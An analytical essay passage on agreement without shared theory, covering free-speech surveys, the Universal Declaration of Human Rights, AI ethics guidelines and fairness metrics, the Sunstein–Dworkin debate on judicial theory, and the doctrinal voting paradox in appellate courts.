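The gap persists in recent surveys, although their questions differ from the earlier ones. In October 2024, The Future of Free Speech (2025), a research group at Vanderbilt University, surveyed people in 33 countries, and Latham reports that more than 52,000 took part. In most countries, people strongly supported free speech in the abstract. Support was lower and more divided for allowing statements that offend minorities or the respondent's own religion, support homosexual relationships, or insult the national flag.

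In September 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,075 American citizens whether various acts violate free speech (*Freedom of Speech*, 2025). Most such surveys ask instead what speech a government should allow. YouGov's question comes closer to measuring what people think the principle covers, because someone can think that a ban on flag burning violates free speech and still favor the ban. The table combines the "definitely" and "probably" answers and omits people who were unsure.

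| Act | Violates free speech | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| The government blocks a newspaper from publishing an article | 81% | 11% |
| Police shut down a peaceful protest | 77% | 15% |
| A public university cancels a speaker because of controversial views | 56% | 32% |
| The government bans the burning of American flags | 47% | 42% |
| A public school forces students to say the Pledge of Allegiance | 47% | 42% |
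| An employer fires someone for an offensive post online | 39% | 48% |
| A social media company removes a post that breaks its rules | 27% | 63% |

On flag burning, 33% thought a ban definitely violated free speech and 32% thought it definitely did not, so many people were sure of opposite answers. Americans agree that free speech rules out censoring newspapers, but they disagree about whether it protects symbolic acts or restrains private companies. A politician who promises to defend free speech can win support from people on both sides of those questions.

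Some Americans may have no details in mind. Freedom Forum's *Where America Stands* (2025), a survey of 813 people by two marketing firms, found that nine in ten consider the First Amendment vital, but without a prompt, a quarter could not name any of the five freedoms it protects. Many of these people presumably trust that the amendment protects something important but have not yet formed a view that would put them at odds with their neighbors.

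People can also share a principle, understand it the same way and still disagree about the facts. Good Authority's *What we learned about free speech in 2025* describes research by Emily Kubin and colleagues, who found that people across the political spectrum support censoring ideas they perceive as harmful and false. Two people might both accept a narrow exception to free speech for dangerous falsehoods, but disagree about whether to suppress a claim about vaccines because one thinks it is false and the other thinks it is true. Defining free speech more precisely would not resolve their disagreement.

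On democracy more broadly, Goldman, Drutman and Pocasangre (2024) report in *Democracy Hypocrisy* that 82% of the 6,000 adults they surveyed in November 2022 called democracy a fairly or very good system. But only 27% of the respondents they followed from 2017 to 2022, under two presidents, gave the democratic answer every time across some 30 questions. The figure fell to 8% when the researchers added hypothetical cases in which a president acts alone.

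The drop from 82% to 27% exaggerates the gap, because the second figure requires a person to give the democratic answer to all 30 questions. If a person has a 96% chance of giving the democratic answer to each question, independently of the others, her chance of giving it to all 30 is 0.96 to the power of 30, or about 29%. A population of people like her would be nearly unanimous on any single question, but the share who gave the democratic answer every time would still be close to the 27% that Goldman and colleagues report.

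Their comparisons of single questions are stronger evidence. In 2019, when Donald Trump was president, 65% of Republicans thought Congress should oversee the president. In 2022, under Joe Biden, 92% of the same Republicans did, and their support for media scrutiny had risen from 63% to 85%. Democrats' answers differed by about six points between the two presidencies. The Republican shift is hard to explain if each person had a settled private reading of the principle, since they should have applied it to both presidents. Some may sincerely have thought that one president needed more watching than the other, but the question was about members of Congress and presidents in general.

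### When the abstract question divides people more

Abstract statements do not always attract more agreement than narrower ones. The Institute for Governance and Civics (2026) examined American opinion on social media. People were more divided over whether the internet should be an uncensored "free-speech zone" (48% agreed and 29% disagreed) than over a narrower question about the obligations of platforms.

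One explanation is that a general principle wins wide support when it is vague enough for people to interpret in their own ways. "Online speech should be uncensored" is general but not vague. It covers an enormous number of cases and leaves little room for exceptions. Someone who wants platforms to remove threats has to reject it, though she could accept that free speech online is important. The explanation doesn't fit every result, because 89% accepted McClosky's statement about free speech for all, which was also unqualified. Americans may applaud "free speech" as a phrase but think of "uncensored" as a policy.

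### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948, by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain gave the best-known account of how such an agreement was possible. In his introduction to UNESCO's essay collection *Human Rights* (1949), he described a meeting at which someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The champions replied, "we agree about the rights but on condition no one asks us why."

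Maritain thought the reasons mattered, and he believed that his own justification of human rights was the only one with a firm foundation in truth. But he argued that he could agree on practical conclusions with people who were just as sure of their own justifications. In Sunstein's terms, he was describing agreement on mid-level principles among people who disagree about general theory.

Maritain was not one of the Declaration's drafters. The historian Samuel Moyn, in *On the champions of human rights*, writes that Maritain took no direct part in making it, although he had argued publicly for human rights since 1942. Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, calls his formal involvement brief. The remark about not asking why is therefore an anecdote about a UNESCO meeting, and it doesn't show whether the drafters felt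 the same way.

The essays in the UNESCO volume came from a 1947 inquiry in which UNESCO, then directed by the biologist Julian Huxley, asked scholars and public figures around the world for their views on human rights. UNESCO also convened a group in Paris that *UNESCO and the United Nations Rights of Man Declaration* lists as the Committee of Experts on the Philosophical Principles of the Rights of Man. Its members concluded that people from different traditions could agree on a list of rights. Later writers often called the group the "Philosophers' Committee" and treated its work as evidence that human rights are universal.

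The anthropologist Mark Goodale recalls encountering this argument in the introduction to *Letters to the Contrary*, his collection of replies to the inquiry. When he told a political theorist that anthropological research had never supported the universality of human rights, the theorist answered, "But what about the UNESCO Philosophers' Committee?" Goodale traces the popularity of the story of the committee to the legal scholar Mary Ann Glendon, who relied on the 1949 volume, in which UNESCO printed only a selection of the replies.

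In *The Myth of Universality* (2018), Goodale uses archival research to dispute the usual interpretation of the inquiry. The commission that drafted the Declaration received the committee's report coldly and declined to circulate it. The respondents also disagreed more than the usual account implies. In *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale notes that several of them proposed scientific approaches, instead of human rights, as the basis for a new world order. He thinks the most serious challenge to the usual account comes from a group of replies about human rights in a colonial world. Two of these came from Humayun Kabir and S. V. Puntambekar, who wrote because Huxley wanted to broaden the inquiry. Even the 1949 selection contained Gandhi's reply, which put duties before rights.

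This is a strong objection to citing the inquiry as proof of a worldwide consensus. If some respondents did not want a declaration of rights at all, they disagreed about more than its foundations. But the objection does not refute Maritain's idea as an account of what the delegates did in 1948, because the evidence for that account comes from the delegates' own debates.

Those debates show that the Declaration's foundations are incomplete. Its first article describes human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience". An earlier draft attributed this endowment to nature, and Brazil's delegation wanted to add that human beings are made in the image of God. The delegates removed the reference to nature and did not add one to God. This let an atheist vote for the same words that a Catholic could read as a statement about creation.

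The Declaration is equally incomplete about how its principles apply. Article 5 prohibits torture and "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment" but doesn't list the punishments that qualify. European governments put nearly the same words into the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950, and the European Court of Human Rights applied them in *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978). A court on the Isle of Man had ordered three strokes of the birch for a fifteen-year-old boy who had assaulted another pupil. Six judges found the punishment degrading. The British judge, Gerald Fitzmaurice, disagreed, and admitted that his own schooling, in which corporal punishment was normal, might have influenced his view. All seven judges accepted the prohibition, and they could disagree about whether it covered this punishment without a theory of human dignity.

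The political scientist Jack Donnelly (2007), in *The Relative Universality of Human Rights*, proposed a way to reconcile the shared list with such disputes. According to *Neither Relative nor Universal* (2008), a critical reply, he holds that human rights are fairly universal as concepts, more relative in particular conceptions of them, and more relative still in their implementation. On this view, everyone on the *Tyrer* court had the concept of degrading punishment, but Fitzmaurice had a different conception of it. The distinction describes the disagreement well but gives a government little help in predicting which punishments the next court will forbid.

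### Guidelines for ethical AI

Between about 2016 and 2019, governments, companies and professional bodies published dozens of documents on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 of them for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019) and recorded which principles each contained. No principle appeared in all 84, but transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, non-maleficence (doing no harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

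Despite this convergence, Jobin and colleagues found substantial differences in how the documents interpreted the principles, why they considered them important, to whom or what they applied them, and how they proposed to carry them out. The counts also depend on the researchers' decision to group related terms under one heading. A document that asked companies to explain individual decisions and one that asked them to disclose their use of AI could both count toward transparency, even though a company could meet either demand without meeting the other.

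Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues found much the same thing in a larger collection. In *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), they reviewed 200 guidelines and policies and identified at least 17 recurring principles. Transparency was again the most common, appearing in about four-fifths of the documents, but documents that shared a principle still attached different demands to it. Similar words now appear in the written principles that some developers use to train AI models.

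Differences over fairness can be mathematical. Suppose a court uses an AI system to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. In group A, 50 of 100 people will reoffend, and in group B, 20 of 100 will.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
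| Of these, people flagged by mistake | 10 | 4 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged by mistake | 20% | 5% |

Someone who defines fairness as warnings that are equally reliable for both groups will approve of this system. Someone who thinks innocent people in both groups should face the same risk of a false alarm will object, because that risk is four times as high in group A. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect system that catches the same share of reoffenders in each can satisfy both people. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica and the makers of COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in American courts, had a public dispute along these lines. Both sides could have signed any of the 68 guidelines that endorse justice or fairness.

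### Inferring verdicts from principles and principles from verdicts

If we know that two people share a principle, we can predict some of their verdicts. Two Americans who believe in free speech will probably both object if the government blocks a newspaper article. But a pollster would have to ask them about specific cases, because she could not tell from the principle alone that they would agree about the newspaper and might well disagree about flag burning.

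Inferring shared principles from shared verdicts is no safer. Reason's *Survey* (2025) breaks down the American results of the 33-country study by 2024 presidential vote. Among both Trump voters and Harris voters, 89% would allow criticism of the government. On that question alone, the two groups seem to have the same view of free speech. But 76% of Trump voters and 54% of Harris voters would allow statements that offend minorities, and 47% of Trump voters and 35% of Harris voters would let the media publish information that might affect national security. A judge or official who used their agreement about criticism of the government to settle either of the other questions would be deciding something the two groups had never agreed on.

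## Whether agreement can do without theory

Sunstein thinks judges usually shouldn't try to avoid this problem by agreeing on a theory of free speech and deriving every answer from it. His reasons mostly concern courts, since he thinks legislatures and social movements are better places to fight over fundamental principles. His critics doubt that judges can do without theory, and some doubt that an agreement without theory is worth much.

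### Sunstein's seven reasons

A court has to decide cases even if its members will never agree about justice. If judges had to reconsider what rights are for in every dispute over a contract or a parade permit, they would get little done, and Sunstein thinks society would be less stable. He also thinks judges show respect for each other and for litigants when they leave fundamental questions alone, much as friends who disagree about the Middle East sometimes agree not to discuss it. He would prefer judges who vote to keep *Roe v. Wade* to do so without denying that a fetus is a human being, and judges who strike down the death penalty to do so without calling it brutal.

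The argument from respect is weaker than the one from stability. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child may feel that the court owed him an answer on that point, not silence. Sunstein accepts that open disagreement can express respect. He also lets judges challenge a deep commitment if they can't resolve the case otherwise, or if the commitment rests on a plain error of fact or logic or denies some people's basic dignity.

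His third reason is that human values are too varied for a simple theory. Suppose a judge thinks the Constitution protects speech because democracy needs it. This explains why the government can't ban a political pamphlet, but less clearly why it can't ban an abstract painting. A theory based on personal autonomy covers the painting, but it may have trouble explaining why courts protect the pamphlet more strongly than an advertisement. A theorist could include several values in her theory. Sunstein replies that she would probably have to learn from particular cases which values to include, so his argument counts more against starting with a theory than against ending with one.

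A ruling also does less harm to the losing side when judges say less about the theory behind it. In Sunstein's words, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because the court has not rejected their deepest convictions and they may win next time. For example, a church might challenge a town's ban on Sunday parking and lose. If the court says only that the ban applies to everyone, the church can return with a better case. But if it says that religious belief is a preference like any other, every believer in the state has lost something. This argument has much less force in a case like *Roe*, where many people on the losing side cared more about the decision than about the theory behind it.

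Fifth, incompletely theorized agreements leave room for moral change. Judges once found it natural to compare gay relationships to incest, and many later found the comparison bizarre. Sunstein thinks that if judges had worked out a complete theory of equality in the earlier period, the law might not have changed. Jeremy Bentham had argued that reasoning from past decisions ties people too closely to existing practice. Sunstein answers that courts reasoned by analogy from *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools, to strike down segregation elsewhere. This is a good answer to Bentham, but a court can extend a bad precedent in the same way.

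The sixth reason is that judges have limited time and ability. *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) requires American police to tell arrested suspects about their rights before questioning them. A philosopher with a good theory of voluntary action might show that some suspects confess involuntarily after hearing the warnings, and that others confess freely without hearing them. Sunstein would still keep the rule, because courts can apply it and it protects roughly the right people.

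Finally, judges have to treat earlier decisions as fixed. Thousands of judges and legislators with different aims made the law, so a judge who wanted all of it to follow from one theory would have to disregard many cases. This reason depends on the role of precedent in law. A moral philosopher who finds that one of her past judgments doesn't fit the rest can change her mind. A hospital ethics committee is in between, since like a court it has little time and many disagreements, but it may be free to abandon its earlier decisions.

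### Deciding which cases are alike

To follow precedent, a judge has to know which past cases resemble the new one, and critics argue that she needs a theory to identify them. English and New York courts faced this problem when they had to decide whether people injured by faulty products could recover damages from a seller or maker with whom they had no contract. Leiter (2012), in *In Praise of Realism (and Against 'Nonsense' Jurisprudence)*, discusses these cases, drawing on the legal scholar Edward Levi.

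| Year | Product | Injured person | Recovered damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1837 | Gun | The buyer's son | Yes |
| 1842 | Carriage | A coachman | No |
| 1851 | Lamp | The buyer's wife | No |
| 1852 | Mislabeled poison | A woman whose husband bought it from a druggist | Yes |
| 1916 | Car with a defective wheel | A driver who bought it from a dealer | Yes |

By the 1850s, the courts were distinguishing products that are dangerous in themselves, such as poison, from products that are not, such as lamps. A car looks much more like a carriage than like a jar of poison, so on that comparison the manufacturer should have won *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* But Judge Benjamin Cardozo held Buick liable because a car is dangerous if its maker is careless. The same is true of a carriage, which suggests that the coachman should have won too.

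Counting shared features would not have helped. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that any two things are as similar as any other two if every possible feature counts equally. Suppose that any group of the five cases in the table counts as sharing a feature, however artificial. A group that contains both the car and the carriage can include or leave out each of the other three cases, so there are 2 to the power of 3, or 8, such groups. The car and the poison also appear together in 8 groups, as does every other pair. The car resembles the carriage more than it resembles the poison only if somebody first decides that some features matter more than others.

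Some critics conclude that lawyers do not reason by analogy. In *Bad beginnings*, Alexander (1996) responds to Sunstein among others that people can reason about law in various ways, but that analogical reasoning in law is "a fantasy". Such a critic could say that Cardozo was really applying a principle about carelessness, and that comparing the car with guns and poison added nothing.

Sunstein concedes that a judge needs a principle to compare cases, and that poor explanations of relevant similarity may push lawyers toward general theory. He also admits that analogies won't settle much between people who have almost nothing in common, although he thinks the same is true of every kind of reasoning. In court, precedents provide some common ground even for judges who dislike them. He expects analogies to settle less outside the law.

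But Sunstein denies that the principle has to come from a theory. A person can know that slavery is wrong without knowing exactly why, just as she can know that dropped objects fall without knowing any physics. If a moral theory implied that slavery was acceptable, she would have good reason to reject it. He thinks that theories of law usually develop out of agreed outcomes, and that lawyers should judge a theory partly by how well it accounts for decisions they have thought about carefully.

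This is a good reason not to wait for a theory before condemning slavery. It was less helpful to judges in the Buick case, because both sides could cite settled cases and the judges had to decide which of them mattered. Developers who use collections of judged cases to guide AI systems have the same difficulty.

When it is unclear whether two cases are alike, Sunstein sometimes asks who should decide. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), a man had offered a gun in exchange for cocaine. He faced a minimum sentence of thirty years if this counted as using a firearm in connection with a drug crime. The Supreme Court ruled that it did, partly because bartering a gun puts it into the hands of people who are breaking the law. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented because he thought using a gun meant using it as a weapon.

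Sunstein agrees with Scalia's result. He argues that courts should not stretch a harsh criminal law to cover a case that is plausibly different from the obvious ones and that legislators probably never considered. This lets a judge decide the case without a theory of why guns and drugs are a bad combination, but she still needs a view about what courts should leave to legislatures, which is also a theoretical question. Lawyers may find it easier to agree on, but a judge who thinks courts should carry out a statute's broader purpose may reject Sunstein's answer.

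### Dworkin's case for theory

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in "In Praise of Theory" (1997), and later in his book *Justice in Robes* (2006), that judges can't rule theory out in advance, however modest they want to be.

Dworkin thought judges should look for the principles that make the best sense of the law as a whole. He proposed two tests. First, a principle has to fit the law, which means explaining enough of what courts and legislatures have already decided. Second, if several principles fit well enough, the judge should choose the one that gives the law the best moral justification. Dworkin meant this as a claim about what the law is, as Leiter Reports (2013), a philosophy blog, emphasizes, and not only as advice for cases that the law leaves open.

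A judge could apply the two tests to the product cases as they stood before 1916. The principle that a seller answers only to his own customer explains the carriage and lamp cases, but not the gun or poison cases. The principle that sellers of inherently dangerous things answer to anyone they injure fits all four fairly well. A third principle, that people must take care to avoid injuries they can foresee, is hard to reconcile with the carriage case. But it may offer the best moral justification, because there seems to be little reason to deny a coachman compensation merely because somebody else signed the contract. A judge who followed Dworkin might choose this principle and treat the carriage case as a mistake. Sunstein complains that Dworkin doesn't say clearly how much fit a judge may give up for a better principle.

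Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, with superhuman time and ability, who works out such a theory for the whole of the law. He didn't expect this of real judges, who start with the case in front of them and usually stop at a narrow principle. But someone can always object that this principle conflicts with another that judges need to justify a larger part of the law. The judge then has to look for something more general that resolves the conflict, and someone may challenge that as well. Dworkin called this justificatory ascent.

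Dworkin's central example was *MacPherson*. The distinction between dangerous and harmless products may have seemed secure until somebody asked how it fit the general idea that people should take care not to injure others. Dworkin thought a judge can't know beforehand which cases will lead to a question like that, though he didn't think every case does. He wrote that there is "no a priori limit" to the ascent, and Leiter agrees on that point.

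Leiter worries about what constrains a judge who moves from particular cases to more general principles. A lawyer for Buick could also have appealed to a more general principle, such as that businesses should be able to choose whom they make promises to and what risks they accept. If the law places no real limits on such arguments, skilled lawyers can start from the same cases and reach opposite conclusions.

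He also cites research by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein, who found that in fields such as environmental protection, labor law and sex discrimination, judges' votes depended greatly on the party of the president who had appointed them. Leiter uses this against Dworkin, but it is also a problem for Sunstein's theory. American judges rarely cite grand theories in their opinions, and they work with shared precedents, yet in these fields they do not reliably reach the same verdict. Republican and Democratic appointees did vote similarly in some other areas, including criminal appeals and property rights, but Miles and Sunstein could not tell whether the law was constraining them there or whether they did not disagree much.

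Sunstein replies to Dworkin that judges should have "a presumption rather than a taboo" against high-level theory. They should theorize if they can't decide a case well, or at all, without doing so. They may also adopt a theory for a whole area of law, but only if they are very sure it is correct. Sunstein thinks this may have happened in antitrust law, which American judges gradually reorganized around economic efficiency.

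Sunstein also offers the early twentieth-century Supreme Court as a warning. The Court relied on a general theory about the limits of government, and in *Lochner v. New York* (1905) it struck down a law that limited bakers' working hours. The theory later failed as the Court confronted new cases. The example is useful, but it exposes a weakness in Sunstein's test, because the justices who decided *Lochner* may have been very sure that their theory was correct.

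After these concessions, Sunstein and Dworkin would handle most cases much the same way. They would still disagree about what a judge should do if she can decide a case on narrow grounds but faces a serious challenge to those grounds. Sunstein describes a judge who knows that the Constitution generally bans discrimination against women and generally permits discrimination against disabled people, but who can't really explain why. Suppose a disabled woman whom a state agency refused to hire argues that both kinds of discrimination are wrong for the same reason. Sunstein's judge could follow the precedents and rule against her, while Dworkin's would have to find a principle that justifies the difference or consider whether the precedents are wrong.

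The argument from respect now seems to favor Dworkin. The woman has asked a reasonable question, and Sunstein's judge has no answer for her. Sunstein's best reply is that the legislature may be a better place to take her question, and Congress did ban this kind of discrimination in the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. He thinks courts get their legitimacy from their place in a broader democratic system, and that consistent principles alone can't supply it.

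They also disagree about whether the law already contains an answer for the judge to find. For Dworkin, the principles that best justify the law as a whole determine the woman's rights, even if no judge has worked them out. Sunstein doubts that a body of law made by so many people over so many years has that kind of unity. He thinks lawyers can aim for consistency within an area, such as sex discrimination, but may have to tolerate conflicts between areas.

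### Agreeing on something unjust

Judges who are allowed to leave conflicts in place might also leave injustices in place. Sunstein admits that people can agree on a bad rule, such as his hypothetical ban on work by anyone under twenty. He makes the same point about analogies. Officials might all wrongly agree that a ban on same-sex marriage is like a ban on marriage between an uncle and his niece.

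Sometimes a low-level reason is enough to correct the mistake. One argument against marriages between uncles and nieces is that an older relative can pressure a young woman into marrying him. That argument doesn't apply to two unrelated women of the same age. But an official may think both bans are justified because both relationships depart from traditional marriage. Someone who thinks this similarity is irrelevant will have to discuss what marriage laws are for.

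The Supreme Court relied on both precedent and principle in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), when it recognized a right to same-sex marriage. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion cited earlier marriage cases, including the 1967 decision that struck down bans on interracial marriage, and appealed to the principle that choosing whom to marry is part of individual autonomy. The comparison with interracial marriage probably persuaded some people who had no theory of autonomy, but others could accept the 1967 decision and say that it was only about race. To answer them, the majority needed something more general than the precedent.

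Sunstein replies that incompletely theorized agreements have only partial virtues. He writes that a stable but unjust system should probably become less stable. He doesn't think agreements deserve respect whatever their content, and he would let judges confront a view that denies people's basic dignity. That exception is important, but it is difficult for the parties to a bad agreement to apply. The officials who compare same-sex couples to uncles and nieces may not believe they are denying anyone's dignity.

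A more theoretical court would not necessarily do better. Its members could agree on an unjust theory, and a mistaken theory can do more damage than a mistaken analogy because it covers more cases. The objection still shows that agreement is weak evidence of justice. When judges unanimously reach the same conclusion from different theories, those differences add little support for it if all the judges grew up with the same prejudice, since each may have interpreted his own theory to fit that prejudice.

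### When the facts change

People who agree for different reasons may also stop agreeing when the facts change. Some people who oppose a dam to protect an obscure fish hope that the fish will yield a medicine. If chemists found a way to design every useful drug without studying animals, these people would lose their reason to oppose the dam, while people who believe in obligations to species would keep theirs. Sunstein sees this as an advantage because he wants agreements to stay open to new facts and perspectives, and an agreement that never responded to evidence would be hard to correct.

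An agreement reached for different reasons can be more or less fragile than one based on a single shared reason, depending on how many votes it has to spare. Suppose that five judges on a court of nine favor a verdict, each for a different reason, and that each reason independently has a 10% chance of failing when new evidence appears. The majority is lost if even one reason fails. The chance that all five survive is 0.9 to the power of 5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that the court changes sides. If the five judges had shared a single reason, that chance would have been 10%.

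Now suppose that all nine judges favor the verdict. If they have nine different reasons, five must fail before the majority disappears, which has a probability of less than one in a thousand. If all nine rely on the same reason, the probability of losing the majority is still 10%. The figures are invented, and real reasons often fail together, but they suggest that diverse reasons make a broad agreement more secure and a narrow one less so.

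The agreement to keep *Roe* was narrow. Sunstein's imagined judges supported it for reasons of precedent, women's equality, privacy and the ineffectiveness of abortion restrictions. In the real decision he had in mind, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), five justices voted to preserve *Roe*'s central right and four to overrule the case. Three of the five, Sandra Day O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and David Souter, wrote that personal liberty and the force of precedent together outweighed any reservations they had about *Roe*. The other two, Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens, thought *Roe* was right. This difference affected the ruling itself, because the three upheld a 24-hour waiting period that Blackmun and Stevens would have struck down.

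Judges can base a verdict on a precedent they think was wrongly decided, but only if the new case is close enough to the old one. In 2016, Chief Justice John Roberts voted in dissent to uphold a Texas law that required abortion doctors to have admitting privileges at a nearby hospital. Four years later, he voted to strike down a nearly identical Louisiana law because he thought the Court had to follow the Texas decision, even though he still disagreed with it. The four justices who voted with him thought the Texas decision was correct. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), Mississippi asked the Court to uphold a ban on most abortions after fifteen weeks of pregnancy. Roberts voted for Mississippi, though he would not have overruled *Roe* completely.

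Five other justices did vote to overrule *Roe*. *Dobbs* is still weak evidence that an agreement without a shared theory can't last, because the Court's membership had changed. None of the five justices who had preserved *Roe* in 1992 was still on the Court. Clarence Thomas was the only justice who took part in both decisions, and he voted to overrule *Roe* both times. The earlier majority was lost because presidents had appointed new justices, most of whom did not accept any of its members' reasons as sufficient, rather than because those reasons had stopped supporting the same verdict.

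A shared theory might not have saved *Roe*. If all five justices in 1992 had relied on the same theory of privacy, their successors could have rejected that theory too. The justices' different reasons may even have helped *Roe* survive in 1992, because those with reservations about it could still rely partly on precedent.

The history counts more against Sunstein's argument that judges must treat precedents as fixed points. Lower courts had to follow *Roe* until 2022, whatever their judges thought, but the Supreme Court could overrule it whenever five justices were willing. The justices could disagree about how much respect for precedent should count, as they could about other reasons.

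*Dobbs* provides little evidence about what happens when facts change, because the majority argued that *Roe* had been wrong from the beginning and the dissenters attributed the decision to a change in the Court's membership. Of the four reasons Sunstein listed, the claim that abortion restrictions do not protect fetuses in practice was the most vulnerable to new evidence. If the bans that followed *Dobbs* turned out to prevent many abortions, a judge who relied only on that claim would have had to reconsider her vote, while one who relied on women's equality could have accepted the same evidence and kept hers.

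## What later courts can take from a verdict without a shared reason

Lower courts have to follow a majority's decision while it stands, which is hard when the judges in the majority gave different reasons. A lower-court judge can see who won, but she also has to work out which later cases are similar enough to come out the same way, sometimes without a reason that most of the higher court accepted.

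### How a verdict can win when every reason loses

Suppose a defendant is liable if he broke a contract (P) or if he was careless (Q). Three judges hear the case.

| | Broke a contract (P) | Was careless (Q) | Liable (P or Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No, 2–1 | No, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 |

Most of the judges think the defendant is liable, even though most think he broke no contract and most think he was not careless. None of them has made a logical mistake.

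The U.S. Supreme Court produced this pattern in *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949). The Constitution lets federal courts hear lawsuits between citizens of different states, but the Court had decided in 1805 that residents of Washington, D.C., are not citizens of a state. Congress later passed a law that let them bring such suits. Justice Robert Jackson and two colleagues thought Congress could do this through its separate power to govern the District. Justice Wiley Rutledge and one colleague rejected that theory but thought the District should count as a state for this purpose. The other four justices rejected both theories. The Court therefore upheld the law five to four, even though six justices rejected Jackson's theory and seven rejected Rutledge's.

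Cohen's *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* analyzes a more recent example in detail, *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). Congress had ordered a company that left the coal business in 1965 to pay for its former miners' health care. Four justices thought this took the company's property without compensation. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought it took no property but was so arbitrary that it denied the company due process. The four dissenters saw neither violation. The company won, although five justices rejected the property claim and only Kennedy accepted the due process claim. The four who accepted the property claim said they did not need to decide the due process claim, so counting the vote on it as eight to one against depends partly on their evident lack of sympathy for it.

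Kornhauser and Sager (2004) recall having earlier named this pattern the doctrinal paradox. Their standard example runs the other way. A defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Two of three judges think the contract was valid and two think he broke it, but only one thinks both, so the defendant wins the vote on liability.

A court can run into the paradox even when a case seems to raise a single issue, because the justices may also disagree about whether to keep a precedent. In *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007), taxpayers challenged government spending that they said benefited religious groups. They needed *Flast*, a 1968 decision allowing some suits of this kind, to cover their case and remain good law. Six justices thought its logic covered the case, and only two wanted to overrule it. The taxpayers still lost five to four, because those two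 voted with the three justices who thought *Flast* did not apply. Cohen advises lawyers to ask the Court to overrule precedents more often, since persuading even one justice could change who wins.

Cohen counts about twenty previously known paradoxes in the Supreme Court's history and adds eleven like *Hein*. These are few among the many thousands of cases the Court has decided, but some are important.

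### Why a different voting rule doesn't solve the problem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that judges cannot avoid the paradox by switching to another voting rule of a very broad kind, such as one that requires a larger majority. The rules they considered turn individual yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions into a set of judgments for the group, and must meet three conditions.

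- **Universal domain.** The rule accepts any combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are rational.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which person holds which set of judgments.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what its members think about that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

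They also wanted the group's judgments to be complete (the group accepts each proposition on the agenda or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). If the agenda contains two independent propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction, no rule can satisfy all of these requirements.

The judges in the table above show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the court accepts a proposition can depend only on how many judges vote for it. "He broke no contract", "he was not careless" and "he is liable" have two votes each. If two votes are enough, the court accepts all three, which cannot all be true. If two votes are not enough, the court can accept neither that he broke no contract nor that he is liable. Completeness then forces it to accept that he did break the contract and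 that he is not liable, though each of these has only one vote. But someone who broke the contract is liable, so the court contradicts itself again.

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements. If one judge's views prevail whenever the group's judgments conflict, the rule is no longer anonymous. If the court accepts only what its members unanimously believe, its judgments are consistent but many questions stay undecided. Judges could also vote on the two grounds and derive the verdict from the results, but this violates systematicity because they no longer treat the verdict like the other propositions.

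Some groups can decide every proposition by majority vote without contradicting themselves. List and Pettit describe a theorem about people who can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. If the number of people is odd, the majority's views are those of the person in the middle, which are consistent. Judges A, B and C can't be lined up this way. Each of them is alone in accepting or rejecting some proposition and so would have to stand at an end of the line, but there are three judges and only two ends.

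### Voting on outcomes or on reasons

Courts usually vote on outcomes. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, the political theorist Christian List connects this practice with what he calls the minimal liberal account of collective decisions. On this account, a group should decide only what to do and leave its members' reasons private. On the opposing comprehensive deliberative account, the group should also decide on its reasons in public, and its decision should follow from them. List places Sunstein's view of courts nearer the minimal liberal account and Dworkin's nearer the comprehensive deliberative one.

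List's example of habitat protection makes a good case for voting on outcomes. Three legislators want to protect a natural habitat. One has a scientific reason, one a religious reason and one an economic reason, and each rejects the others' reasons. If they vote on the reasons, each reason loses by two to one. A legislature that could act only on reasons the majority accepted would leave the habitat unprotected, although every member wants to protect it.

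The argument for voting on reasons is that a court has to explain its decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit* describes how a panel of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, argued about this openly in a dispute between a landowner and a supermarket company. The lawsuit could continue only if the landowner had standing to sue and the company lacked legal immunity. Judge Julio Fuentes thought both conditions held. Judge Morton Greenberg thought the landowner had standing but the company was immune. Judge Thomas Ambro thought the company was not immune but the landowner had no standing.

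So two of the three judges believed the company should win. But Ambro treated his colleagues' view of standing as settled, went on to immunity, and voted for the landowner. He argued that the court's reasoning should support its judgment. Greenberg replied that the panel should count its members' views of the outcome, as federal appeals courts had long done, and that "two out of three is a majority."

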